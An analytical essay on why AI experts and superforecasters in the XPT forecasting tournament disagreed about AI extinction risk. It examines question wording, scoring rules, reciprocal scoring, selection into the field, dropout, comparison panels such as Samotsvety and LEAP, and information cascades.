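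In the discussion under the institute's announcement, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected both groups' answers to shift less than the public's, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem agreed, predicting a smaller effect for experts and a still smaller one for superforecasters, but pointed out that even a much weaker effect could be huge. If the experts' estimates fell by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000, that would fit everything the employee had said and would close the gap. These are only predictions. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the list of rare events on either group.

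The experts might have given higher numbers because they were uncomfortable with very small ones, and wrote 1% or 3% where a superforecaster with the same opinion would write 0.1%. The forecasts offer some indirect evidence that this was not the main cause. Both groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%, so the experts were able to write a tiny number when they thought it was right, though it may have helped that natural risks have a base rate to copy and AI does not. The ratio between the two groups' forecasts is also nearly as large for AI catastrophe by 2100 as for extinction, with the superforecasters at 2% and the experts at 12%. Neither number is tiny, so if discomfort with small numbers were the main cause, the ratio should have been much closer to 1.

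The groups may also have understood the word "cause" differently. Suppose a terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus that kills everyone. An AI expert might count this as extinction caused by AI, while a superforecaster might count it as extinction caused by a pathogen. The survey of AI researchers gives this some support, since the way the question described the cause doubled their median. But this can explain only part of the gap in the XPT. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from all causes was 1%. Even if they had attributed all of that risk to AI, the AI experts' figure would still have been three times as high.

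The superforecasters' answer was fairly stable. In the separate survey about AGI, their median before they assumed anything about AGI's arrival was 0.225%, rather than 0.38%. These figures differ by a factor of 1.7, about the same as the largest wording effect among AI researchers. Effects of this size could explain a noticeable part of the gap if they raised the experts' figure and lowered the superforecasters', but they would need to be considerably larger to explain all of it.

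A direct test would be to randomly vary the form of the question within each group and see whether the ratio changes. That would show how much of the gap depends on the form, but not which form is most accurate, since nobody knows the true probability of extinction. To compare accuracy, researchers can ask about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Pavel Atanasov, who helped plan the XPT, was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. In the first few hundred people's forecasts, some ways of asking about low probabilities produced more accurate answers than others. Karger didn't know whether this would hold in a larger sample, or even whether people do better when they think hard about a rare event than when they give the first number that comes to mind.

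## Can a forecast about extinction be rewarded for accuracy?

Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money. The XPT's organisers tried to get round this by paying participants to predict one another's answers, but the medians of 3% and 0.38% are personal beliefs, which earned nothing. This lack of payment is a serious problem for judging which group is more accurate. It is a weaker explanation of why the groups disagree, because it applied to both, and the one experiment that measured the effect of payment found a modest one.

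### Why honesty usually pays

A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is one. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and reports r. The score will be (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The other part, (r − p)², is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. Since lower scores are better, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 90% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

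Many rules that look sensible fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, without the squaring, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so they would do best by pretending to be certain. Economists can choose from several rules that pass. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods* lists logarithmic and spherical scores alongside the quadratic score, which is the Brier type.

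Even under a proper scoring rule, a badly designed prize can discourage honest forecasts. Witkowski (2021) warns in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that winner-take-all contests encourage forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting their beliefs. Sensible forecasts will rarely finish first out of hundreds, but reckless ones might if the forecaster is lucky.

### Why extinction breaks the rule

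If the XPT's organisers had promised to pay everyone in 2100 according to their Brier score, participants or their heirs could have collected only if humanity survived. In that case, the penalty for a forecast of r would be r², so a forecaster who cared only about the money should have reported 0%, whether they believed the risk was 0.38% or 30%. Paying by a rule that is proper for elections would therefore reward people for denying the risk of extinction.

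Forecasts about the distant future are also hard to reward, even for catastrophes that leave most people alive. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it is very hard to get people to care about a $10 reward for an accurate forecast about 2100. At 5% interest, $10 in 2100 was worth about 22 cents in 2022, and few of the participants can expect to be alive then. For the short-run questions, the organisers did use a proper scoring rule, and they set aside grant money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030.

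Suppose we ignore both problems and assume that forecasters could be paid even after extinction. If the true probability is 3%, reporting 0.38% worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score by (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007. Reporting 52.6% instead of 50% for a fair coin toss worsens it by about the same amount. The loss is also the same if the true probability is 0.38% and the forecaster reports 3%. At $100 per full point, it comes to about seven cents, which is too little to motivate anyone to spend a weekend reading about AI.

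The same insensitivity makes track records almost useless for checking who exaggerates rare dangers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probabilities of many events, spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports every probability exactly. G does the same except that he reports anything below 1% as 1%, and so overstates one-in-a-million risks ten-thousand-fold. Under the Brier score, they would have to make around a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

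That number is so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so good luck on one set doesn't cancel good luck on the other. Forecasters who answer the same questions are easier to compare. Suppose two of them forecast events that each have a true probability of 3%, and one always says 3% while the other always says 0.38%. By a rough calculation, they would need about 450 events for a 95% chance that the first scored better. Forecasters could realistically be tested on that many cases of rare weather or company bankruptcy, but human extinction is a single event.

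The logarithmic score, which the forecasting website Metaculus uses, is more sensitive to small probabilities, but it penalizes underestimating them more than overestimating them. It depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Reporting 0.38% when the truth is 3% lowers the score by 0.036 on average, while reporting 3% when the truth is 0.38% lowers it by 0.019. The penalty for reporting zero for something that then happens is infinite. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that a forecaster with only a rough idea of the risk should report the high end of their range.

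Any proper scoring rule, including the logarithmic and Brier rules, rewards forecasters for reporting the average of the values they consider possible. Someone torn equally between 0.1% and 10% should report about 5%, but might feel that 1%, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, describes their view better. Two people with exactly the same doubts could therefore report 5% and 1%, and no payment in the XPT corrected such differences.

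### Paying people to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. The organisers recruit people with good records and divide them into two teams that work separately. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median. The organisers know both medians once everyone has answered, so they can pay within days even if the question is about 2100. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 imagined a newspaper contest whose entrants win by picking the faces that the other entrants will pick.

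Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why people might report their real beliefs in such a contest. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers could agree on a careless one. Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe three people who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they have settled on any of these answers, none of them gains by changing theirs alone. The careless answers are ruled out if the players know that one of them always works hard, and if they all expect hard work to lead everyone to the same number. It is hard to expect that for AI, because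 people who spent months on the question in the XPT gave answers from far below 0.1% to well above 50%.

The paper also has a mathematical model of the contest. A forecaster puts in effort e and gets an estimate of the truth with an average error of zero and a variance of 1/e, so more effort gives a better estimate. The forecaster then loses α times the squared distance between their report and the truth, because they care about being right, and π times the squared distance between their report and the others' average, because of the prize. They also bear the cost of the effort. The best report is a weighted average:

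(α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π).

If everyone's estimate is unbiased, a forecaster's own estimate of the truth is also their best guess of the others' average, so reporting it honestly is the best strategy. A bigger prize also makes effort more worthwhile.

An AI expert might believe 5% but expect superforecasters to say 0.5%. If the truth and the prize matter equally to this expert, the formula gives 2.75%. If the prize matters nine times as much, it gives 0.95%. The prize then rewards knowing how another group forecasts, and it moves the report away from the expert's belief. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris an extreme example, in which someone paid to predict what a random person in New York thinks about a complicated subject might do best by saying 50%, whatever the truth is.

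The method's designers knew about this danger and tried to avoid it by using only forecasters with strong records, whom the other team would expect to be unbiased. That should work well for elections, but it works much less well for extinction, on which nobody has a record, and in a tournament whose two groups expected each other to be wrong.

They also considered private information. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language will ignore it if the other team is unlikely to have seen it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. But if years of building AI systems teach people something about the danger that they can't easily pass on, 50 superforecasters won't find it by searching, and an expert paid to match their forecast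 would have to leave it out.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes another problem with reciprocal scoring, which gets worse with each new tournament. The XPT's medians are now public, so anyone who wants to score well can start from them and adjust a little for recent news. Estimates from different groups could then converge even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

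For each long-run extinction question in the XPT, participants stated their own belief and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in the field would say. Only the predictions could earn money. Hadshar calls the XPT's long-run forecasts incentivised, but Karger explained that the organisers' report focuses mainly on the unpaid beliefs. Asking for beliefs separately was sensible, because the expert in the example above could honestly write 5% as a belief and 0.5% as a prediction without losing any reward. But the beliefs were checked no more carefully than answers to an ordinary survey, except that participants had to defend them to teammates.

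### Does the payment make any difference?

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on questions they could check. They recruited 1,479 people through Prolific to forecast ten things for the end of that month, including Covid cases, the weather, the stock market and oil prices. The researchers then excluded 195 people, mostly for failing attention checks, rushing, or giving impossible answers. Everyone received $5, and five people in each of three randomly assigned groups could win another $100. The groups differed only in how the researchers chose the winners.

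| How the researchers chose the winners | People | Error of best guess | Error over full range | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Closest to the actual outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Closest to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |

The errors are medians, measured in standard deviations above or below the average of the group with random prizes, so lower is better. "Full range" covers all five points that people gave for each quantity, from their 5th percentile to their 95th. Both groups whose prizes depended on their forecasts did better than the group with random prizes. Those two groups did equally well on their best guesses. Over the full range, the people who aimed at the truth did slightly better than the people who tried to match the superforecasters, by a margin that chance would produce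 about 3% of the time.

This is decent evidence that people who predict what good forecasters will say work about as hard, and do about as well, as people who predict events. But the questions suited the method, because an ordinary person guessing what superforecasters will say about the price of oil can hardly do better than look up the current price, and there is nothing similar to look up about extinction. The experiment also didn't compare reciprocal scoring with a proper scoring rule, because only the top five won anything, which put the group paid for accuracy in the kind of contest that Witkowski warns about.

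The size of the effect matters more for the gap between experts and superforecasters. The chance of a prize, worth a little over a dollar per person on average, improved the median score by about 0.19 units. Seventeen superforecasters took the same survey with prizes for accuracy and scored −0.87. That was 0.34 units better than members of the public with the same incentive, a larger difference than the prize made. The superforecasters also spent more than two hours on the survey. We can't convert these units into a ratio like the one between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, but nothing here suggests that people are wrong by a factor of eight when they aren't paid for accuracy.

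Even if the lack of payment had a large effect, it would explain the gap only if it raised experts' forecasts or lowered superforecasters'. Perhaps busy experts wrote down a round number like 5% when more thought would have led them to a lower one. This would be easy to test by paying random members of both groups for their predictions and comparing their forecasts with those of unpaid members.

The second study in *Reciprocal Scoring* had two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect deaths from Covid. The teams converged on recommendations that the researchers think look good in hindsight. Agreement alone would prove little, because the researchers were paying the forecasters to agree.

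### The best predictors gave lower estimates

XPT participants predicted each other's answers, so the organisers could rank them by the accuracy of those predictions. In both groups, people who predicted others better gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction and catastrophe. Hadshar gives the medians for the top fifth of each group (16 superforecasters and 5 AI experts).

| Risk from AI | All superforecasters | Top-fifth superforecasters | All AI experts | Top-fifth AI experts |
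|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

If forecasters who are good at predicting people are also good at predicting the world, the experts' typical estimate is much too high and the superforecasters' is probably too high as well. The gap for 2100 also shrinks when only the best predictors in each group are compared, from a factor of eight to less than three for extinction, and to 1.6 for catastrophe. For extinction by 2050, though, the best predictors among the experts still gave a probability 40 times as high as their superforecaster counterparts did.

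With five experts, the median is one person's answer. If the third and fourth had been replaced by two of the more worried experts who just missed the top fifth, the median could have been 2% instead of 0.24%. The superforecasters' median is more reliable, but 16 people's forecasts are still weak evidence in such a long-running disagreement.

The superforecasters ranked above the experts at predicting other people's forecasts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may know how their friends think. That is a good explanation for their advantage over the experts, but it doesn't explain why the experts who predicted better were also less worried.

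A simpler mechanism might explain that. Most people assume that others think roughly as they do. An AI expert who puts the risk at 0.24% will tend to guess that superforecasters also gave a low number, and be about right, while one who puts it at 20% will tend to guess too high. The first expert earns a better score without knowing more about AI. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare experts with the same beliefs and see whether those who better predicted the superforecasters' answers were also more accurate about other things.

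In their 2022 proposal, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call measures based on other people's opinions a "silver standard". They say, fairly, that such measures deserve trust only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help to predict things that researchers can check. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) treat them as one of five ways to spot skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who predict other people's forecasts well are also more accurate on short-range questions, but no conclusive evidence for long-range ones. The XPT did not show this connection at the group level. The superforecasters were better at predicting others' forecasts, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that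 had resolved by mid-2025. I consider the top-fifth figures only a reason to move somewhat towards lower estimates.

### Confirmation-seeking, or a danger that comes late?

In their 2025 journal paper on the XPT, Karger and colleagues say that the two groups' failure to persuade each other would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents weighing each clue about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when embarrassing feedback was less likely. Unlike a forecast about next year, a forecast about 2100 will almost certainly never embarrass the person who made it.

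They offer two findings in support. People who believed strongly in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts were not particularly extreme. These people also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The finding about extreme forecasts is hard to interpret because an honest person would produce the same pattern if AI really is going to become dangerous later. A person can think, without seeking confirmation, that the AI of 2028 will probably not kill everyone and that the AI of 2060 might. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, even the sceptics put nearly all of the danger after 2100.

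Looking at how the risk builds up over time can help tell the explanations apart. The AI experts' medians imply a yearly risk of extinction of about 0.0025% up to 2030, 0.05% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.04% from 2050 to 2100. These figures are crude because they come from subtracting medians. The experts' yearly risk levels off after 2050, but it should keep climbing if distance from feedback were inflating their estimates, since fewer and fewer participants will be alive to hear that they were wrong. The superforecasters' yearly risk keeps climbing, and is nearly five times as high after 2050 as in the two decades before.

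The survey after the tournament supports the same conclusion. Participants who assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070 estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The AI experts' median was 6% for 2100 and 7% for 2200, and the superforecasters' was 1% and 3%. So the experts' estimates seem to depend much more on when they expect AGI than on how far ahead they are forecasting. But the experts' median covers all the AI experts, and the strongest believers among them may have answered differently.

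Strong believers in the risk may have overestimated other people's forecasts because they assumed that others think as they do, or because they work among people who share their worry. The possibility that the danger will come late can't explain this error. Someone who finds an argument overwhelming may also wrongly expect it to persuade teammates over four months. A person who misjudges other people in these ways can still be right about AI.

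Confirmation-seeking is a good explanation of why the debate changed so few minds, and it applies equally to sceptics and believers. It doesn't explain why the experts began with higher estimates than the superforecasters.

### What a forecast does to a reputation

Forecasters also have reputations to protect. Someone who gives a high probability of a pandemic or financial crash risks sounding alarmist, and someone who gives a low one risks being remembered for missing a disaster. Someone who gives a 20% chance of extinction also risks sounding alarmist, but no one would survive to blame a forecaster who said 0.01%. A forecaster who cared only about their reputation afterwards would therefore give a low probability of extinction and a higher one for catastrophes that most of humanity would survive.

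In practice people probably care more about what their colleagues think now. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a high p(doom) as a way to signal identity and commitment in the AI safety community. A commenter under *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?* senses a race in some circles "to be as doomy as possible". The commenter works on or worries about AI risk and admits to being biased towards taking it seriously. Superforecasters may feel pressure to give low numbers, since their reputation depends on cool judgement and a high probability of extinction could look like a lapse. The evidence for this is anecdotal.

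The XPT allows a rough check on whether AI experts exaggerated to impress each other. If they had, their median should have risen once teammates could see their forecasts, but it fell from 6% to 3%. Some of that fall may reflect who dropped out, and some may reflect a fear of sounding alarmist in front of experts from other fields and, later, superforecasters. The final 3% is still hard to attribute to showing off to teammates. The check can't rule out pressure from before the tournament, because an expert who has told colleagues for years that the risk is 20% will probably write 20% when alone as well.

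## Were the experts worried before they became experts?

Some of the experts were probably worried about AI before they began studying it. People who fear AI have more reason than others to study it and to spend four months discussing the risk of extinction. A group of AI experts could therefore give high estimates even if working on AI had taught them nothing about the danger. This might explain a good part of the gap between the experts' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, though it wouldn't show that the experts are wrong.

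The experts' median in the XPT reflects only the opinions of people who went into a relevant field, agreed to take part, and stayed long enough to answer. Worried people may be more or less likely than others to do each of these things.

### How a field fills up with worried people

Suppose 3,000 students have read the same material about AI. A thousand put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, a thousand at 1% and a thousand at 10%. Of these groups, 1%, 2% and 8% respectively go on to work in the field. An institute then invites all the new experts to a long forecasting tournament. Four in ten of those who put the risk at 0.1% or 1% accept, but only one in ten of those who put it at 10% do, because the rest are too busy working to prevent extinction.

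| Belief about the risk | Students | Enter the field | Join the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 8 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 80 | 8 |
| **Median belief** | **1%** | **10%** | **1%** |

The median in the field is ten times the students' median of 1%, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. The median among experts in the tournament happens to be 1% again, because few of the most worried experts took part.

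The result also holds if opinions vary continuously instead of falling into three groups. Suppose they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale around a median of 0.38%, with about two thirds of people within a factor of ten of it. By a rough calculation, the median in the field would reach 3% if people were 2.5 times as likely to enter it for every tenfold increase in their estimate. That effect doesn't seem large for a field that some people enter because they think everyone's life depends on it.

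Some defenders of the experts reply that the same process should distort the superforecasters' median, since forecasters who became alarmed may have left forecasting to work on AI. This effect is much weaker. When the 110 worried and unworried experts in the example leave the student population, the median among the remaining 2,890 is still 1%. Departures would noticeably shift the superforecasters' median only if a large share of them had left.

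A better reply is that people also enter a field because they have found a good argument for its importance. An engineer who reads a dam's inspection reports and concludes it might fail may well apply for a job in dam safety. The engineer was worried before becoming an expert, and may still be right about the dam. If the students who believed the risk was 10% had read more carefully than the others, the experts' median would be a better estimate than the population's.

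Selection weakens the argument that so many experts can't all be wrong. In the example, anyone who already knows what the 3,000 students think learns nothing more about AI from the 110 experts' opinions.

### Did worry lead people into AI?

The most direct evidence is that 42% of the XPT's experts (about 34 people) had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters (about eight). Effective altruists have argued for years that AI might end humanity, so many of these experts may have heard the argument before they chose their careers. But the 42% covers experts from every field, including the 15 generalists who study long-run threats, and the share among the 32 AI specialists could be quite different. Some experts may also have gone to a meetup because their work had already made them worried.

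Not all of the AI experts studied AI's dangers for a living, and the sample included well-published AI researchers from leading university and company laboratories. A participant in one of the institute's later projects thought that many of the XPT's AI experts had given extinction little more thought than the average AI researcher had, but later became less sure.

Among people who build AI, selection could even favor the less worried. A student who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may not want to work on it. If 8% of the least worried students went into AI and only 1% of the most worried did, the field's median estimate of the risk would be 0.1%.

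Surveys of ordinary AI researchers are useful here because they include people whether or not they are interested in extinction. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was still 5%. The team's 2022 survey had drawn on only two of those six venues, and adding the other four made no notable difference to opinions. Unless worried researchers were much more likely to respond, a desire to prevent disaster is a poor explanation of the 5%.

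There is some evidence that people were generally pessimistic before they became experts. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Rodriguez pointed out that participants who gave high estimates for one kind of risk tended to do so for the others, and Karger agreed. Knowledge of AI can't easily explain why someone is also unusually worried about nuclear war. Karger also offered a more charitable explanation, that the risks themselves may be correlated because a fragile world would handle all of them badly. He didn't think the XPT could distinguish between these explanations.

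### Who agreed to take part?

Only 17% of the AI researchers invited to the 2022 survey responded, and their median estimate of the risk was 5%. Half of the respondents is about one in twelve of the researchers invited, so the median could in principle have been 5% even if the other eleven in twelve thought the risk was lower.

That would take a very strong link between being worried and being willing to answer, and there is little evidence for one. Murphy and colleagues, who reviewed earlier surveys when they designed LEAP, cite a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom in which people working on theoretical AI were more likely both to respond and to worry about AI's negative effects. Murphy and colleagues also cite a 2018 paper by Grace's team, whose respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations, both of which were associated with more optimism about when human-level AI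 would arrive. These findings are good reasons to distrust a survey with a low response rate, but neither measures how much the missing answers would change the median estimate of extinction risk.

The XPT took around 50 hours of work over four months, much more than a survey. Karger thought the most alarmed experts might have been too busy to join, as in the last column of the example. He was only a little concerned about this, because the XPT's experts gave estimates similar to those in earlier studies. That is a reasonable answer, since busy people are more likely to fill in a short survey than to join a long tournament. But it doesn't address who enters the field, because the experts in the earlier studies had chosen their careers too.

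Three superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, which suggests that the gap between the two groups is wider than the results show. If those three had joined and answered zero, the median of the 88 superforecasters' answers would hardly have moved. If 30 more people like them had joined, the median would have fallen to a level that about a third of the actual participants were already at or below. Because superforecasters' answers varied so much, that level could be well under the actual median of 0.38%. Nobody knows how many others stayed away for the same reason.

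One reader of the XPT report suggested that the tournament selected experts who are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will end humanity. Superforecasters are used to spending their spare time on difficult questions about the future, but few AI researchers do this, so the ones who agreed to take part may be unusual. This could explain some of the experts' worry, and the institute could test it by giving both groups a personality questionnaire. But researchers who only filled in a survey also gave a median of 5%, though for a broader outcome, so openness is unlikely to be the main reason.

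### Who stayed to the end?

A reported 51% of experts dropped out of the XPT, compared with 19% of superforecasters. If the experts who weren't worried had lost interest and left, the median estimate of extinction risk among the remaining experts would have been higher.

Dropout can't have created the gap, though, because the gap was there at the start. When participants first forecast alone, the AI experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%, a ratio of 12, compared with 8 at the end. Worried experts may still have been more likely to stay, but any effect this had on the experts' median was smaller than the effect of whatever lowered it to 3%.

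Dropout may not have removed many people's answers. The final medians for extinction by 2100 include forecasts from 29 of the 32 AI specialists and 88 of the 89 superforecasters. If 19% of those 89 had left and their forecasts had been removed, only about 72 would have remained. So either the organisers kept the last forecasts of people who left, or many of the dropouts had gone before the organisers counted 89. If they kept the forecasts, leaving early only prevented people from revising them.

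The reasons participants have given for staying or losing interest don't have much to do with AI either. Some stayed because they had made a commitment or wanted the prize money. Others did less over the months because the tournament was so much work. Losing experts for reasons like these makes the group smaller but doesn't change how worried it is on average, unless worried people are also more persistent.

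### Good forecasters who worry about AI

Another way to look for selection is to examine the risk estimates of people who have strong forecasting records and also belong to the community that worries about AI. Their estimates should be low if forecasting skill leads people to low estimates, and high if the community matters more.

Samotsvety, the forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25%, comes close to this description. Its founders recruited people with very strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They also found some members through social connections, which brought in more effective altruists. Samotsvety (2022) gives separate estimates for the five members who were not highly engaged effective altruists before they joined. (Eleven members took part in all, so a commenter's figure of thirteen seems to be a mistake.)

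| Samotsvety's estimate | All 11 members | The 5 not highly engaged before joining |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |

The takeover question assumes that no other catastrophe happens before AI is advanced enough to attempt a takeover. For each estimate, the group dropped the highest and lowest answers and averaged the rest as odds. If dropping those answers made little difference, the six members highly engaged with effective altruism must have put the chance of takeover near 40%, almost three times as high as the other five did. Yet the other five were slightly more confident that AGI would arrive by 2100. Within Samotsvety, members closer to effective altruism thought AI would be more dangerous, but about as likely to arrive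 this century.

Even the five less engaged members were much more worried than the XPT's superforecasters. Their 14% for takeover isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' figures for extinction or mass death. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the five gave a 23% chance of existential catastrophe, and the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, and the question about it had no deadline, but these differences would need to have a very large effect to explain a factor of 23.

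The five may not be a good example of forecasters from outside the community. Their group, Samotsvety, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings, and some members became more involved in effective altruism after joining. About five of the eleven also had some expertise in AI. Samotsvety's members therefore differed from most superforecasters in who they spent time with, what they read and how much they knew about AI, and it is hard to tell which of these raised their estimates. The group also dropped the highest and lowest of the five answers, which left only three.

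The group might also be better at forecasting than superforecasters. The member who compiled the estimates believed this, while admitting to bias. In the discussion under *Samotsvety’s AI risk forecasts*, the compiler based the claim partly on two forecasts that superforecasters had got wrong, one about Covid cases. Another commenter objected that anyone who looks can easily find a few bad forecasts from any group, and that a fair comparison would need questions chosen in advance. A superforecaster agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could.

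A reader in the same discussion pointed out that Metaculus users had estimated 2 to 2.5%, about a tenth of Samotsvety's estimate. The compiler gave that figure little weight because Metaculus encourages people to make quick forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than one in five of its AI forecasters had done work comparable to reading Carlsmith's report. This criticism is fair, but people who choose to read a long report on how AI might take power are also likely to be more worried than people who don't.

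Forecasting skill doesn't seem to predict the estimate within the XPT either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. I think forecasters' communities predict what they will say about AI better than their track records do, although a community can attract people because it is right, not only because it is alarming.

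### A broader panel of experts

The XPT's organisers invited applications, whereas LEAP's mostly began with lists of prominent people. They looked for highly cited computer scientists, people with top-rated papers at AI conferences, leading economists, staff at AI companies, and researchers at institutions that lead the debate on AI policy. LEAP's experts gave a median estimate of 5% for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for the XPT's AI experts. We would expect LEAP's estimate to be lower if the XPT's methods had attracted too many worried people.

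The XPT's experts were 2.4 times as worried as LEAP's and 5.6 times as worried as the XPT's superforecasters. The two expert panels differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference between them to the choice of experts. If that choice did explain it all, it would account for about half of the catastrophe gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters on a logarithmic scale.

Most of LEAP's experts are economists or policy researchers, who may differ from technical experts in what they know as well as in why they take part. If technical knowledge makes people more worried, a panel with fewer technical experts would give a lower median even if selection played no part. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between types of expert in the first three waves, which makes this less of a concern, but those waves asked about AI's progress and its effects on society,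 not about mass death.

LEAP also has a problem with participation. The 280 participants whom Murphy and colleagues count by field came from lists of 4,013 people, so about 7% took part. The share was 11% for policy and 3.5% for industry. When the researchers give more weight to participants with under-represented characteristics, their main results hardly change. But they can't weight by how worried people are about AI, because they can't observe this in those who didn't take part. Recommendations from participants led to another 172 invitations, and people may tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do.

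Both panels used the same threshold for catastrophe, but LEAP's experts also forecast the risk under specific scenarios for AI progress, which may have affected how they thought about the question without a scenario. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to assume rapid progress by 2030, their median forecast was 10%, close to the XPT experts' 12%. The XPT's experts may have expected faster progress than LEAP's did. The XPT's experts had also debated the subject for months, whereas the median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

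Finally, the XPT's experts answered in 2022 and LEAP's in 2026. AI advanced very quickly in between, which may have made the XPT's experts more worried. If so, they would now give a figure above 12%, and the difference between the two panels would be larger than it looks. But governments and companies also paid much more attention to the danger during those four years, which may have made the XPT's experts less worried. In that case, some of the fall from 12% to 5% would have happened even if LEAP had asked the same people.

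## Do experts' estimates rest on one another?

Experts' estimates do rest on one another to some extent. Many people who study the risk from AI have read the same few books and reports, and some XPT participants took their forecasts more or less directly from these. The 29 AI experts' answers may therefore be only as informative as a handful of independent ones. That makes their median of 3% less reliable, but it doesn't show that 3% is too high. Superforecasters learn from one another too, so their 0.38% has the same weakness.

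### How a crowd can agree on very little evidence

People can have good reasons to copy each other and still all end up wrong. Economists call this an information cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines it as a situation in which a person who has seen what others did should follow them, whatever their own information suggests.

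Suppose several people must announce, one after another, whether a new technology is dangerous. They all start at even odds, and each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. They hear the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. (Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own clue.)

- Ann's clue points to danger, which makes the odds 7 to 3. She says "dangerous".
- Bob's clue also points to danger. He can infer Ann's clue from her verdict, so his odds are 49 to 9, and he says "dangerous" too.
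- Carol's clue points to safety. It cancels out one of the other two, which leaves odds of 7 to 3 in favour of danger. She should say "dangerous" despite her own evidence.

Dan, who speaks fourth, knows that Carol would have said "dangerous" whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He therefore says "dangerous" whatever his own clue is, and so does everyone after him. Thirty people can agree in this way based on only two clues. A crowd like this is wrong about 15% of the time. If all 30 people shared their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 1% of the time.

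*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and what everyone knows beforehand slightly favours restaurant A. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence that B is better. If the one person with evidence for A chooses first, all hundred go to A.

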